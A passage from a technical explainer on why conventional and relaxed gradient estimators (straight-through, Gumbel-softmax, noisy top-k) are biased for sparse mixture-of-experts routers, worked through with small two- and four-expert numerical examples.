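# Gradient bias from discrete sampling in sparse mixture-of-experts routing

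## Sparse expert layers, routers and the meaning of gradient bias

A sparse mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token (a word or a piece of a word). This lets the model store far more parameters than it uses for any one token. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) built such layers with up to 137 billion parameters. Models have since grown much larger. DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek, 2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token.

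A small network called the router decides which experts run. Neural networks are usually trained with the gradient, which measures how the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) responds to a small change in each parameter. This method doesn't work for the router's choice of one expert over another, so engineers use approximate gradients instead. Many of these approximations are wrong on average, and the average error is called the gradient bias.

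### One token through an expert layer

By the time a token reaches an expert layer, the model represents it as a vector $x$, a list of numbers. The router usually multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix and gets the router logits $r_1, \dots, r_N$, one raw score for each of the $N$ experts. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r_j}}$$

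Take a layer with four experts and logits of 2.0, 1.5, 0.3 and −1.0. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.54, 0.33, 0.10 and 0.03. Top-k routing keeps only the $k$ highest scores, so with $k = 2$ the layer runs experts 1 and 2 and never computes the other two. The layer then multiplies each selected expert's output for $x$ by its gate weight and adds the results.

Designs differ over what the gate weight is. Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbMoE*, use the raw probabilities, which here would be 0.54 and 0.33. Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro (2026), in *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, divide by the sum of the selected probabilities, so that the weights become 0.62 and 0.38 and the output is

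$$y = 0.62\,E_1(x) + 0.38\,E_2(x).$$

The difference matters a good deal when $k = 1$, because a single weight divided by itself is always 1, whatever the logits are, and the router then gets no gradient through the weight. Shazeer and colleagues applied softmax after discarding the unselected experts, which has the same effect. They therefore noted that their gate weights have nonzero derivatives when $k$ is greater than 1.

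Real layers have many more than four experts. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each expert layer has 384 experts to choose from and runs six of them per token, plus one shared expert that every token uses. The model scores experts with a smooth function other than softmax. In the first three expert layers, a fixed hash of the token's identity picks the experts, so there is no routing decision to train. The other expert layers still compute smooth scores and then apply a hard cutoff. Without intervention, routers tend to favour a few experts, which then train faster and get chosen even more often, so developers add some pressure towards even use, known as load balancing.

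The experts that a router does not select can still receive much of its probability. Brogueira and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model whose softmax router picks two of 27 experts, and found that on average 66 per cent of the router's probability fell on experts that did not run.

### The choice as a step function

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in neural networks, works backwards through a calculation and multiplies the derivatives of its steps. A step whose derivative is zero therefore passes no gradient to the steps before it. Softmax doesn't cause this problem, but the top-k cut does, because its derivative is zero wherever it is defined.

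In the four-expert example with renormalised weights, raising expert 3's logit from 0.3 to 0.4 does not change the output, because experts 1 and 2 still have the highest logits and are still the two that run. The same is true at 1.0 and at 1.4. At 1.5 expert 3 ties with expert 2, and just above 1.5 the output jumps from $0.62\,E_1(x) + 0.38\,E_2(x)$ to $0.62\,E_1(x) + 0.38\,E_3(x)$. The selection is therefore a step function of expert 3's logit, with a derivative of zero on both sides of the tie and no derivative at the tie itself. The gradient with respect to that logit at 0.3 is correctly zero, but it contains no information about whether expert 3 would do better or worse than expert 2.

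Using raw probabilities as gate weights changes this only slightly. Raising expert 3's logit then takes some probability away from experts 1 and 2 and shrinks their contributions, so the logit has a nonzero derivative. But the layer never ran expert 3, so that derivative doesn't depend on what expert 3 would have produced. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a change in how the layer weights the chosen experts from a change in which experts it chooses, and point out that conventional training leaves out the second effect.

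Exact ties are rare but still matter, as Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*. The inputs that produce a tie have measure zero, meaning that an input drawn from a smooth distribution almost never lands on one. But a tiny nudge to an input near a tie can switch the experts and change the output abruptly. Tran Huu and colleagues modelled such nudges as a random walk through the input space and proved that the walk eventually reaches a boundary, and that the first boundary it meets is almost surely a tie between just one active and one inactive expert.

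Training moves the boundaries between experts as well as the router's inputs. *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) points out that the selection is also discontinuous in the router's own parameters, so two nearly identical routers can send the same token to different experts. Each update shifts the boundaries slightly, and any token that a boundary crosses goes to a different expert. Shazeer and colleagues had already noted these "theoretically scary discontinuities" and added that they had not yet seen them cause a problem in practice. They were describing whether training worked, and did not measure how far the router's gradient was from the correct one.

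### Estimators, bias and variance

One way to get a useful gradient from a hard choice is to make the choice random. Suppose the layer samples its expert from the softmax distribution, for instance by adding Gumbel noise to the logits and picking the expert with the largest result. Each draw still selects an expert outright, but the loss averaged over all possible draws varies smoothly with the logits, because the probabilities do, so it has an ordinary gradient.

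Computing that average exactly is out of the question in a large layer. There are more than four trillion ways to pick six experts from 384, and each would need its own pass through the rest of the network. Training relies instead on an estimator, a recipe that turns one random draw, or a few, into a guess at the gradient. Write $g$ for the true gradient with respect to one parameter and $\hat g$ for the estimator's value, which differs from draw to draw. Then, with $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over draws,

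$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}[\hat g] - g, \qquad \text{variance} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat g - \mathbb{E}[\hat g])^2\big].$$

Bias is the distance between the centre of the guesses and the truth, and variance is how widely the guesses scatter around their own centre. If training averages $N$ independent draws, the scatter shrinks and the centre stays where it was:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{N}.$$

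To illustrate how much depends on $N$, suppose estimator A has a bias of 0.1 and a variance of 1, while estimator B has no bias and a variance of 100. The table gives the typical error of each, which is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Draws averaged | Estimator A (biased, steady) | Estimator B (unbiased, noisy) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
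| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

With few draws, A is clearly better despite its bias. B overtakes it after about ten thousand draws, and A's error never falls below 0.10, however many draws are averaged.

In their survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) prefer unbiased gradient estimators because they come with convergence guarantees for the optimisation. They say biased estimators can also be useful but need more care. They also want estimators to require little computation and have low variance, which permits larger training steps and so faster learning.

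Large training runs average gradients over many tokens. DeepSeek used batches of up to 94.4 million tokens for its largest model, and each layer with a learned router routes every token separately. The tokens differ, each has its own true gradient, and their errors need not be independent, so the last row of the table can't be applied directly to a batch of this size. Biases on different tokens may point in opposite directions and partly cancel, but this isn't guaranteed, and a bias that points the same way on most tokens remains however large the batch is.

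A gradient estimator's bias is also defined only relative to a particular loss. Liu, Gao and Chen (2023), in *Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training*, analyse a layer that samples its expert at random during training and always uses the top-scoring one afterwards. These two routing rules give different losses with different gradients, so an estimator can be unbiased for the loss under random routing but biased for the loss under the routing used after training.

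### Two other things called bias

In most writing about AI, "bias" means social bias, where outputs treat groups of people unequally. Gradient bias is a property of a calculation, and either kind of bias can occur without the other. For example, a model trained with unbiased gradients could still learn the prejudices in its training data.

The other quantity called a bias is inside the router, which makes it easier to confuse with gradient bias. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, balance the load by adding an "expert bias" $b_i$ to each expert's score just before the top-k selection. After each batch, the training program counts how many tokens each expert received and, without using a gradient, lowers $b_i$ by a small fixed step for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. In the four-expert example, an expert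 bias of 0.25 would raise expert 3's score from 0.10 to 0.35, above expert 2's 0.33, so experts 1 and 3 would run. Expert 3's gate weight would still come from its original score of 0.10, because the bias affects only the selection. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) stresses the same distinction.

Wang and colleagues used the method on a three-billion-parameter model to cut the load on the busiest expert from 52 per cent above the average to 4 per cent above it, with slightly better predictions. DeepSeek-V4 also uses the method. The older approach adds a penalty for uneven use to the loss, and this penalty does send a gradient to the router, which Wang and colleagues call interference. If the penalty is part of the stated loss, though, this is not gradient bias in the sense defined above, because the gradient can be correct for a loss that combines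 prediction and balance.

### How rewards and safety losses reach the router

Developers steer a finished language model largely by scoring its outputs. A reward for a correct answer or a penalty for a harmful one can change the router's learned weights only through a gradient. DeepSeek trained specialist versions of V4 with such rewards. Mohamed and colleagues show that learning from rewards is a case of the estimation problem above, because the model's actions are random draws. Routing adds another discrete choice within each action. In *Router Drift Control*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a token sends no direct gradient to the parameters of an expert that did not run on it, and that two different routes can give identical output probabilities while sending the learning signal to different experts. An answer can therefore be scored correctly while the resulting update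 moves the router in the wrong direction, and someone who watches only the output probabilities may be unable to detect this. The size of the effect in real systems has to be measured, and the other parts of the network, which receive ordinary gradients, may compensate for some of it.

### Two experts and a target between them

The smallest layer that shows the problem has two experts and runs only one of them. Expert 1 always outputs 0 and expert 2 always outputs 1. The target is $t = 0.6$ and the loss is the squared error, so the loss is $(0 - 0.6)^2 = 0.36$ with expert 1 and $(1 - 0.6)^2 = 0.16$ with expert 2. The layer returns the chosen expert's output unscaled, so the router can affect the loss only through its choice.

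Let $d$ be expert 2's logit minus expert 1's. As *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) notes for softmax routers in general, adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only this difference counts. The probability of expert 2 is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}.$$

Suppose training starts at $d = -1$, where $p$ is about 0.27. A layer that always takes the higher score runs expert 1 and has a loss of 0.36. The loss is still 0.36 at $d = -0.5$ and drops to 0.16 only when $d$ crosses zero. Until then, its derivative with respect to $d$ is zero, even though a small increase in $d$ would select the better expert. If the layer draws its expert at random instead, the average loss falls from about 0.306 at $d = -1$ to 0.285 at $d = -0.5$, so gradient descent has a slope to follow.

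The target lies between the two outputs so that a blend of 40 per cent expert 1 and 60 per cent expert 2 hits 0.6 exactly, but no single expert does. This lets us detect methods that differentiate a blend instead of a choice.

The same pair of experts shows why pathwise gradients, the usual remedy for continuous random variables, do not solve the problem here. A pathwise gradient multiplies the rate at which the drawn value changes with the parameter by the slope of the loss at that value. He and Wu (2026) prove in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* that for common discrete variables, no estimator of this form is exact for every differentiable loss. With two experts, the true gradient depends on the difference between the loss at 1 and the loss at 0, but a pathwise estimator uses only the slopes at those two points. If we replace the squared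 error with the loss $3y^2 - 2y^3$, where $y$ is the output, the loss rises from 0 to 1 between the two points but has zero slope at both. The estimator therefore has no variance, but it is always wrong because it returns zero on every draw while the true gradient is nonzero.

He and Wu respond with an estimator that is unbiased for polynomial losses up to a chosen degree and has some bias beyond that. The alternatives they survey have high variance or require extra evaluations of the network.

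## Stating the training objective and finding the gradient term that is left out

Judging a router gradient requires first stating the loss it is meant to lower, which can be the loss under either random or top-k routing.

### Two losses for one router

Let $S$ be a set of $k$ experts, and let $L(S, r)$ be the loss on one token when the layer runs the experts in $S$ and the router logits are $r$. The logits appear in $L$ because they set the gate weights. If $P_r(S)$ is the probability that the router draws the set $S$, the sampled-routing objective is the expected loss:

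$$J_{\text{sample}}(r) = \sum_S P_r(S)\,L(S, r).$$

The deterministic-routing objective is the loss with the top-scoring set $S_{\text{top}}(r)$:

$$J_{\text{top}}(r) = L\big(S_{\text{top}}(r),\, r\big).$$

When $k = 1$, the router can draw an expert directly from the softmax probabilities, but a larger $k$ requires a rule for drawing sets of experts. Zhao and colleagues select each expert independently with probability $1/(1+e^{-r_i})$ and keep only the outcomes with exactly $k$ experts. Gong, Sun and Li (2026), in *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients*, draw experts from the softmax one after another without replacement. For four experts with logits 2.0, 1.5, 0.3 and −1.0, the first rule selects experts 1 and 2 together on 61 per cent of draws, and the second does so on 66 per cent. The two rules therefore define different sampled-routing objectives for the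 same logits, and a gradient that is unbiased for one is generally biased for the other.

Gong and colleagues treat the sampled objective as a substitute for the loss of a softmax-weighted blend of all the experts. If the sampled outputs average to that blend and the loss is convex, the sampled objective is at least as high as the blend's loss. In the two-expert layer without gate weights, the blend's loss is $(p - 0.6)^2$, which reaches zero at $p = 0.6$, while the sampled loss is $0.36 - 0.2p$, which is lowest at $p = 1$. Minimising the blend's loss therefore leaves the router choosing expert 2 with probability 0.6, although a layer that can run only one expert would do best to run expert 2 every time.

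### The product rule and the two terms

The logits enter the sampled objective twice, once through the probability of each set and once through the loss that the set produces. The product rule separates the two effects:

$$\frac{\partial J_{\text{sample}}}{\partial r_i} = \underbrace{\sum_S L(S,r)\,\frac{\partial P_r(S)}{\partial r_i}}_{\text{selection term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_S P_r(S)\,\frac{\partial L(S,r)}{\partial r_i}}_{\text{weighting term}}.$$

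Liu and colleagues derived this split for layers that run one expert, and Gong and colleagues did so for sets.

The weighting term is easy to estimate. It is an average over draws, so the layer can draw a set, run it, and backpropagate through the gate weights as if the set were fixed. The selection term is harder because it compares the losses of different sets, most of which the layer never ran. With $k = 1$ and softmax probabilities it reduces to

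$$\pi_i\,(L_i - \bar L),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss with expert $i$ and $\bar L$ is the expected loss. Gradient descent on this term lowers the logit of any expert that does worse than average and raises the logit of any expert that does better. That is what a router ought to learn, but computing it exactly takes a forward pass for every expert.

Liu and colleagues point out that conventional training sets the selection term to zero. They built SparseMixer, an estimator that approximates this term while still running only one expert. Score-function estimators can recover the term without bias, but with high variance.

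Zhao and colleagues arrive at a similar split by differentiating the output of an ordinary top-k layer. Write $y_S$ for the output when the layer runs set $S$, and $\mathbb{I}[S = S_{\text{top}}]$ for an indicator that equals 1 for the top-scoring set and 0 for every other set. Then

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial r_i} = \sum_S \mathbb{I}[S = S_{\text{top}}]\,\frac{\partial y_S}{\partial r_i} + \sum_S y_S\,\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{I}[S = S_{\text{top}}]}{\partial r_i}.$$

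Conventional training drops the second sum. Away from ties, this changes nothing, because the indicator is a step function and the sum is zero. The omission matters at ties, or everywhere if the stated objective is the sampled one.

The omission also affects parameters outside the router. Parameters in earlier layers change the vector $x$ that the router receives, and so change the probabilities of the sets. The gradients for these parameters therefore also have a selection term, which conventional training leaves out. The gradients for experts in a network's last routed layer have no selection term, because no router depends on those experts' output.

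### The two-expert layer with a gate weight

In the earlier version of the two-expert layer, the chosen output was not scaled. The weighting term there is zero, and conventional training gives the router no gradient at all. Now suppose the layer multiplies the chosen output by its softmax probability. Expert 2 contributes $p$ instead of 1, while expert 1 still contributes 0. The target is still 0.6, so the sampled-routing objective is

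$$J_{\text{sample}} = (1-p)(0.36) + p\,(p-0.6)^2.$$

Since $p$ changes with the logit difference $d$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, the two terms with respect to $d$ are

$$\text{selection} = p(1-p)\big[(p-0.6)^2 - 0.36\big], \qquad \text{weighting} = 2p^2(1-p)(p-0.6),$$

and their sum simplifies to $3p^2(1-p)(p-0.8)$. The sampled loss is therefore lowest at $p = 0.8$.

| | $p = 0.27$ ($d = -1$) | $p = 0.6$ | $p = 0.8$ |
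|---|---|---|---|
| Selection term | −0.049 | −0.0864 | −0.0512 |
| Weighting term | −0.035 | 0 | +0.0512 |
| Gradient of the sampled objective | −0.084 | −0.0864 | 0 |
| Gradient of the deterministic objective | 0 | 0 | +0.064 |
| Sampled loss | 0.293 | 0.144 | 0.104 |
| Deterministic loss | 0.36 | 0 | 0.04 |

At $p = 0.8$ the two terms cancel. Running expert 2 more often would lower the loss, but the larger gate weight would push its output further above the target.

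A layer that samples its expert but keeps only the weighting term stops at $p = 0.6$ instead. Expert 2's scaled output is then exactly right, so the gate weight needs no further correction. But 40 per cent of draws still run expert 1 at a loss of 0.36, so the expected loss is 0.144, above the minimum of 0.104. The conventional gradient is therefore biased for the sampled objective, and this bias makes the router settle at the wrong $p$.

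The biased gradient instead produces the better model if the finished model always runs the higher-scoring expert, because the deterministic loss is zero at $p = 0.6$ and 0.04 at $p = 0.8$. When a deterministic layer runs expert 2, its conventional gradient, $2p(1-p)(p-0.6)$, is the exact derivative of its loss, although the same gradient can be biased when the expert is sampled.

An exact gradient can still fail to train the router. Suppose a deterministic layer starts at $d = -1$. It runs expert 1, which outputs 0 whatever its gate weight, so the exact gradient is zero and the loss stays at 0.36. If the layer samples in the forward pass instead, expert 2 runs on 27 per cent of draws, and the weighting term then raises $p$ towards 0.6 even with the selection term missing. Much of the benefit of sampling in this example therefore comes from running expert 2 at all, rather than from a more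 accurate gradient.

Dividing the logits by a small temperature before sampling brings the two objectives closer. If the gate weight stays at $p = 0.6$, a temperature of 0.1 raises the chance of drawing expert 2 from 60 per cent to 98 per cent. At $d = -1$, however, expert 2 runs only about once in 22,000 draws at the same temperature, so the router has almost no chance to learn from its output.

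### Ties and the average over many tokens

For a deterministic layer, the conventional gradient is exact only for individual tokens. Training lowers the average loss over many tokens, and a change in the router moves some of them across a tie between two experts' scores. Those tokens switch experts, and the conventional gradient leaves out the effect on the average loss.

Suppose many tokens share these two experts and this target, but their logit differences are spread evenly between $d - 1$ and $d + 1$. Take $d = 0$, so that half of the tokens run each expert. A small increase in $d$ shifts the whole spread to the right. It removes tokens at the left end, where the loss is 0.36, and adds tokens at the right end, where the loss is about 0.017. The density is one half, so the derivative of the average loss is

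$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.017 - 0.36) \approx -0.171.$$

The router should increase $d$, but the conventional gradients average about +0.004, so gradient descent lowers $d$ and moves tokens away from the better expert. The average is positive because tokens that run expert 1 contribute nothing and the small contributions from the rest add up to slightly more than zero. The conventional gradients omit a term of −0.175, which comes from tokens switching experts at the tie, where the loss drops from 0.36 to 0.01.

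So a gradient can be exact for every token that is not on a tie and still have the wrong sign for the average loss. The example doesn't predict how large this effect is in a language model, because real layers have many experts and many kinds of tokens, and their errors may partly cancel.

### What the usual gradient lacks for unselected experts

When the gate weights are raw softmax probabilities, an unselected expert's logit gets a gradient only because raising it shrinks the layer's output $y$. That gradient is

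$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = -\pi_i \left\langle \frac{\partial L}{\partial y},\, y \right\rangle \quad \text{for every unselected expert } i,$$

where the angle brackets denote a dot product. Only the factor $\pi_i$ is specific to expert $i$. In the four-expert layer, experts 3 and 4 therefore get gradients of the same sign in a ratio of about 3.7 to 1, the ratio of their probabilities, even if one of them would have been excellent and the other terrible. The selection term $\pi_i(L_i - \bar L)$ has the same factor $\pi_i$ but contains the expert's own loss.

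Many models lack even this uninformative gradient. Renormalised softmax weights don't depend on unselected logits. The same is true if the router scores each expert separately with a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-r_i})$, because each score depends only on that expert's logit. In both cases the prediction loss gives every unselected logit a gradient of exactly zero, although a load-balancing penalty may still move it.

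The experts' own parameters also get too little training signal, for a related reason. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* shows that an expert's expected number of updates is proportional to how often the router selects it. An expert that runs on one token in a thousand gets a thousandth of the updates of an always-active expert, so it may perform poorly simply because it has had little training.

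Finding out what an unselected expert would have done requires running it. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) does this after training, in four open models. It adds Gumbel noise to the scores of the 32 highest-ranked experts and draws alternative sets of experts from those 32.

Load balancing can also bring idle experts into use during training. Suppose every token resembles the one in the deterministic layer stuck at $d = -1$, so that expert 1, with a score of 0.73, is overloaded and expert 2, with a score of 0.27, never runs. With the step size DeepSeek used for V4, each batch lowers expert 1's balancing bias by 0.001 and raises expert 2's by the same amount, so the gap closes after about 230 batches. Expert 2 then runs, and the weighting term starts to raise $p$. But the balancing rule uses token counts and not the loss, so it would bring a worse expert into use in the same way. It also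 changes the deterministic objective during training, because the top-scoring set now depends on balancing biases that aren't updated by gradients.

### Noise before the top-k cut

Early designs used random noise to select some experts that would otherwise be left out. Shazeer and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the logits before the top-$k$ selection. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the router learns how much noise to add for each expert, that the noise sometimes lifts a low-scoring expert into the top $k$ so that it gets some training, and that the layer removes the noise at inference.

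The Switch Transformer, a 2021 design that runs one expert per token, used multiplicative noise, which engineers call jitter, instead of additive noise. In Liu and colleagues' formulation, the layer multiplies each logit by its own random number, drawn uniformly between $1 - a$ and $1 + a$, and runs the expert with the largest result.

Noise of either kind makes the choice of expert random, so the expected loss becomes a sampled-routing objective whose probabilities depend on the noise distribution. Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly, so in the two-expert layer at $d = -1$, expert 2 runs on 27 per cent of draws. If the noise on the difference between the logits is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, expert 2 runs on 16 per cent of draws.

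Jitter departs further from the softmax. Liu and colleagues show that an expert with logit $r_i$ can never run if

$$r_{\max} - r_i > a\,\big(|r_{\max}| + |r_i|\big),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest logit. With $a = 0.1$ and logits of 2.0 and 1.5, the gap is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.35, so expert 2 never runs, although softmax sampling would choose it a third of the time. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged but raises the threshold to 2.35, and expert 2 can run again. The jittered objective therefore depends on the overall level of the logits as well as on the differences between them.

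The probabilities under jitter also have no closed-form expression to differentiate, so to apply their own estimator, Liu and colleagues replaced jitter with a softmax that gives zero probability to every expert beyond this threshold. They considered the cutoff crucial because sampling from the full softmax, which also gives an objective that is easy to differentiate, made the model noticeably worse.

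Noise doesn't restore the selection term, because backpropagation treats the noise as a fixed number and the chosen set of experts as given. It therefore computes only the weighting term of the noisy objective. Noise changes which experts run and get trained, but the gradient still leaves out how the logits change the probability of each choice.

Removing the routing noise after training changes the objective. *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) includes a baseline trained with noisy top-k routing but evaluated with fixed top-8 routing, so the benchmarks test the model under a different loss from the one that training reduced. The mismatch grows if the noise also changes the gate weights. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this kind of inconsistency between training and inference. It therefore adds noise only when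 selecting experts and computes the gate weights from the original scores.

### How leading open models choose experts

Leading open models use deterministic top-k routing at inference, and the available descriptions of their training suggest that they also use it during training. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes deterministic top-k as the basic layer in modern designs and cites the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families as models that use it.

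The evidence is stronger for some models than for others. DeepSeek's list of pre-training settings for V4 includes the balancing step size and a small balance penalty but no router noise. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a router that selects the top k experts by logit plus a balancing bias, then computes gate weights from the logits without that bias and normalises them.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) states that the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 model runs 16 of 896 experts per token. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a study of how to run the model faster, the layer selects the 16 experts with the highest sum of sigmoid score and correction bias, then normalises their sigmoid scores. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes a softmax version in Alibaba's Qwen3.5, whose 397-billion-parameter model runs 10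 of 512 routed experts. Both descriptions concern released models in use, so they don't rule out that the developers added noise during training.

When the loss spikes during DeepSeek-V4's training, the training program temporarily switches to an unusual method called Anticipatory Routing. It picks the experts with an older copy of the parameters and computes everything else with the current ones. During those steps the current parameters don't affect the choice of experts, so their selection term is exactly zero, and the conventional gradient is exact for the loss with those choices held fixed. DeepSeek found that this helped stop the spikes but says it doesn't fully understand why.

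Some studies sample experts during training instead of selecting them deterministically. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), a study of how sparse models scale, uses a sampler based on Gumbel noise. Li and colleagues compared sampling with deterministic routing in a 100-million-parameter model that runs six routed and two shared experts per token. They measured perplexity, where lower scores mean better text prediction. Deterministic routing scored 54.78, sampling all six routed experts scored 55.74, and fixing the top two while sampling the other four scored 55.38. Li and colleagues attribute the worse scores with sampling to unstable training.

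The differences are under 2 per cent and come from one small model. Li and colleagues changed only how the layer picked its experts, and do not describe restoring the selection term. Their result gives reason to doubt that sampling helps when training keeps the conventional gradient, but it does not show how well a router would do if trained with the full gradient of the sampled-routing objective.

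## How Gumbel sampling and its relaxations bias the gradient

Gumbel noise lets a layer sample experts exactly from the router's distribution. Bias enters afterwards, when an estimator replaces the hard choice with a smooth approximation that can be differentiated. The simplest example is a two-expert layer without a gate weight, where the weighting term is zero, so the selection term is the whole gradient.

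### Exact draws from Gumbel noise

The Gumbel-max trick adds an independent random number $G_i$ to each router logit $r_i$ and picks the expert with the largest sum. Each $G_i$ follows the standard Gumbel distribution, so it falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. A program can generate it as $-\ln(-\ln U)$, where $U$ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1.

The proof that this reproduces the softmax is short, and Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity*, set it out in full. Expert $i$ wins with a noisy score of $m$ if its own score is $m$ and every other score is lower. The density of expert $i$'s score at $m$ is $e^{r_i-m}\exp(-e^{r_i-m})$, and expert $j$'s score is below $m$ with probability $\exp(-e^{r_j-m})$. Multiplying these together and integrating over $m$ gives

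$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{r_i-m}\,\exp\!\big(-Z e^{-m}\big)\,dm, \qquad Z=\sum_j e^{r_j}.$$

With $u=e^{-m}$ the integral becomes $e^{r_i}\int_0^\infty e^{-Zu}\,du = e^{r_i}/Z$, which is the softmax probability $\pi_i$. There is no approximation at any step.

Huijben and colleagues also describe the trick as a race. Each expert $i$ arrives after a random time drawn from an exponential distribution with rate $e^{r_i}$. The negative logarithm of that time has exactly the same distribution as $r_i+G_i$, so the first expert to arrive has the highest noisy score. In the four-expert layer with logits of 2.0, 1.5, 0.3 and −1.0, the rates are 7.39, 4.48, 1.35 and 0.37, so expert 1 arrives first with probability 7.39/13.59, or 54 per cent.

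The race also explains Gumbel-top-k, which extends the method to several experts by adding the noise once and keeping the $k$ highest scores. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so once expert 1 has arrived, the remaining waits of the others have the same distributions as at the start. The second arrival is therefore a softmax draw among the remaining experts. Experts 1 and 2 fill the first two places in that order on 39 per cent of draws and in the reverse order on 27 per cent, for the total of 66 per cent that sampling without replacement should give. Gumbel-top-k therefore samples exactly from the rule that Gong and colleagues use, but not from Zhao and colleagues' rule.

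"Temperature" refers to two different settings here. The first is a factor $\beta$ that multiplies the Gumbel noise. This gives exact draws from the softmax of $r/\beta$, so changing $\beta$ changes which experts run and therefore the objective. The second is the temperature $\tau$ of the relaxations below, which divides the scores after the noise is added. Dividing by $\tau$ does not change their order, so the hard choice is the same at every $\tau$.

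### The derivative of a hard draw

In the two-expert layer, the choice of expert depends only on the difference between the noisy logits, $d+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon = G_2-G_1$. Expert 2 runs when this difference is positive, which happens with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. Backpropagation treats $\varepsilon$ as fixed and returns a zero gradient for $d$ on every draw, even though the expected loss changes with $d$.

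The change comes from draws near a tie. Raising $d$ by a small amount $\delta$ pushes a fraction $p(1-p)\,\delta$ of the draws across zero, and each of them switches from expert 1 to expert 2. If $f(y)$ is the loss for an output $y$, the gradient is the density of draws at the tie multiplied by the jump in the loss:

$$\frac{dJ_{\text{sample}}}{dd} = p(1-p)\,\big[f(1)-f(0)\big].$$

Here $f(y)=(y-0.6)^2$, so the jump is $f(1)-f(0)=0.16-0.36=-0.2$. At $p=0.8$ the gradient is −0.0320. Gradient descent should keep raising $d$, since expert 2 is better.

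A single run of the layer evaluates the loss at only one of the two outputs, so it cannot give the jump in the loss between them. Backpropagation gives the slope of the loss at that output, which is $f'(0)=-1.2$ if expert 1 ran and $f'(1)=0.8$ if expert 2 ran. The estimators in this section all use slopes in place of the jump, but they differ in where they evaluate the slopes and how they combine them.

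### Gumbel-softmax and the relaxed loss

Gumbel-softmax replaces the arg max over noisy logits with a softmax:

$$S_i = \frac{e^{(r_i+G_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(r_j+G_j)/\tau}}.$$

The layer then outputs the blend $\sum_i S_i E_i(x)$, so ordinary backpropagation works. According to *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), which named the method, the weights approach a hard choice as $\tau$ falls towards zero and approach equal shares as $\tau$ grows.

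Paulus, Maddison and Krause (2020), in *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator*, state its bias exactly: the gradient is unbiased for the relaxed loss $\mathbb{E}[f(S)]$ and biased for the real one, $\mathbb{E}[f(D)]$, where $D$ is the hard choice. With two experts, let $S$ be expert 2's share. The average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[2(S-0.6)\,\frac{S(1-S)}{\tau}\right],$$

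which at $p=0.8$ and $\tau=1$ comes to about +0.0093. This is the correct slope of a loss that the finished layer will never have. A blend can overshoot the target of 0.6 by a little and then benefit from a smaller share for expert 2, whereas a hard choice can only land on 0 or 1.

Gumbel-softmax also requires an expert layer to run all of its experts, since the blend gives every expert some weight.

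### Straight-through and the loss of the blend

A straight-through estimator keeps the hard choice in the forward pass, so the loss it computes is the real one. In the backward pass it differentiates a smooth substitute. In its plain form the substitute is the softmax probability vector $\pi$. Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models*, who use such substitutes to differentiate simulations of people making discrete choices, write the usual implementation as

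$$\text{hard} + \big(\text{soft} - \text{stop}(\text{soft})\big).$$

The function "stop" returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. The two soft values cancel in the forward pass, leaving the hard value, and only the first soft value contributes to the derivative.

In the two-expert layer, the estimate on each draw is $f'(D)\,p(1-p)$. At $p=0.8$, this is +0.128 when expert 2 runs and −0.192 when expert 1 runs. The weighted average is +0.0640, which is twice the size of the true gradient and has the opposite sign.

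Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, explain where the error comes from, for any number of options. Let $I_i$ be the vector with a 1 for expert $i$ and zeros elsewhere. They write the true gradient for logit $r_k$ as a sum of differences between losses:

$$\sum_i \frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial r_k}\sum_j \pi_j\,\big[f(I_i)-f(I_j)\big].$$

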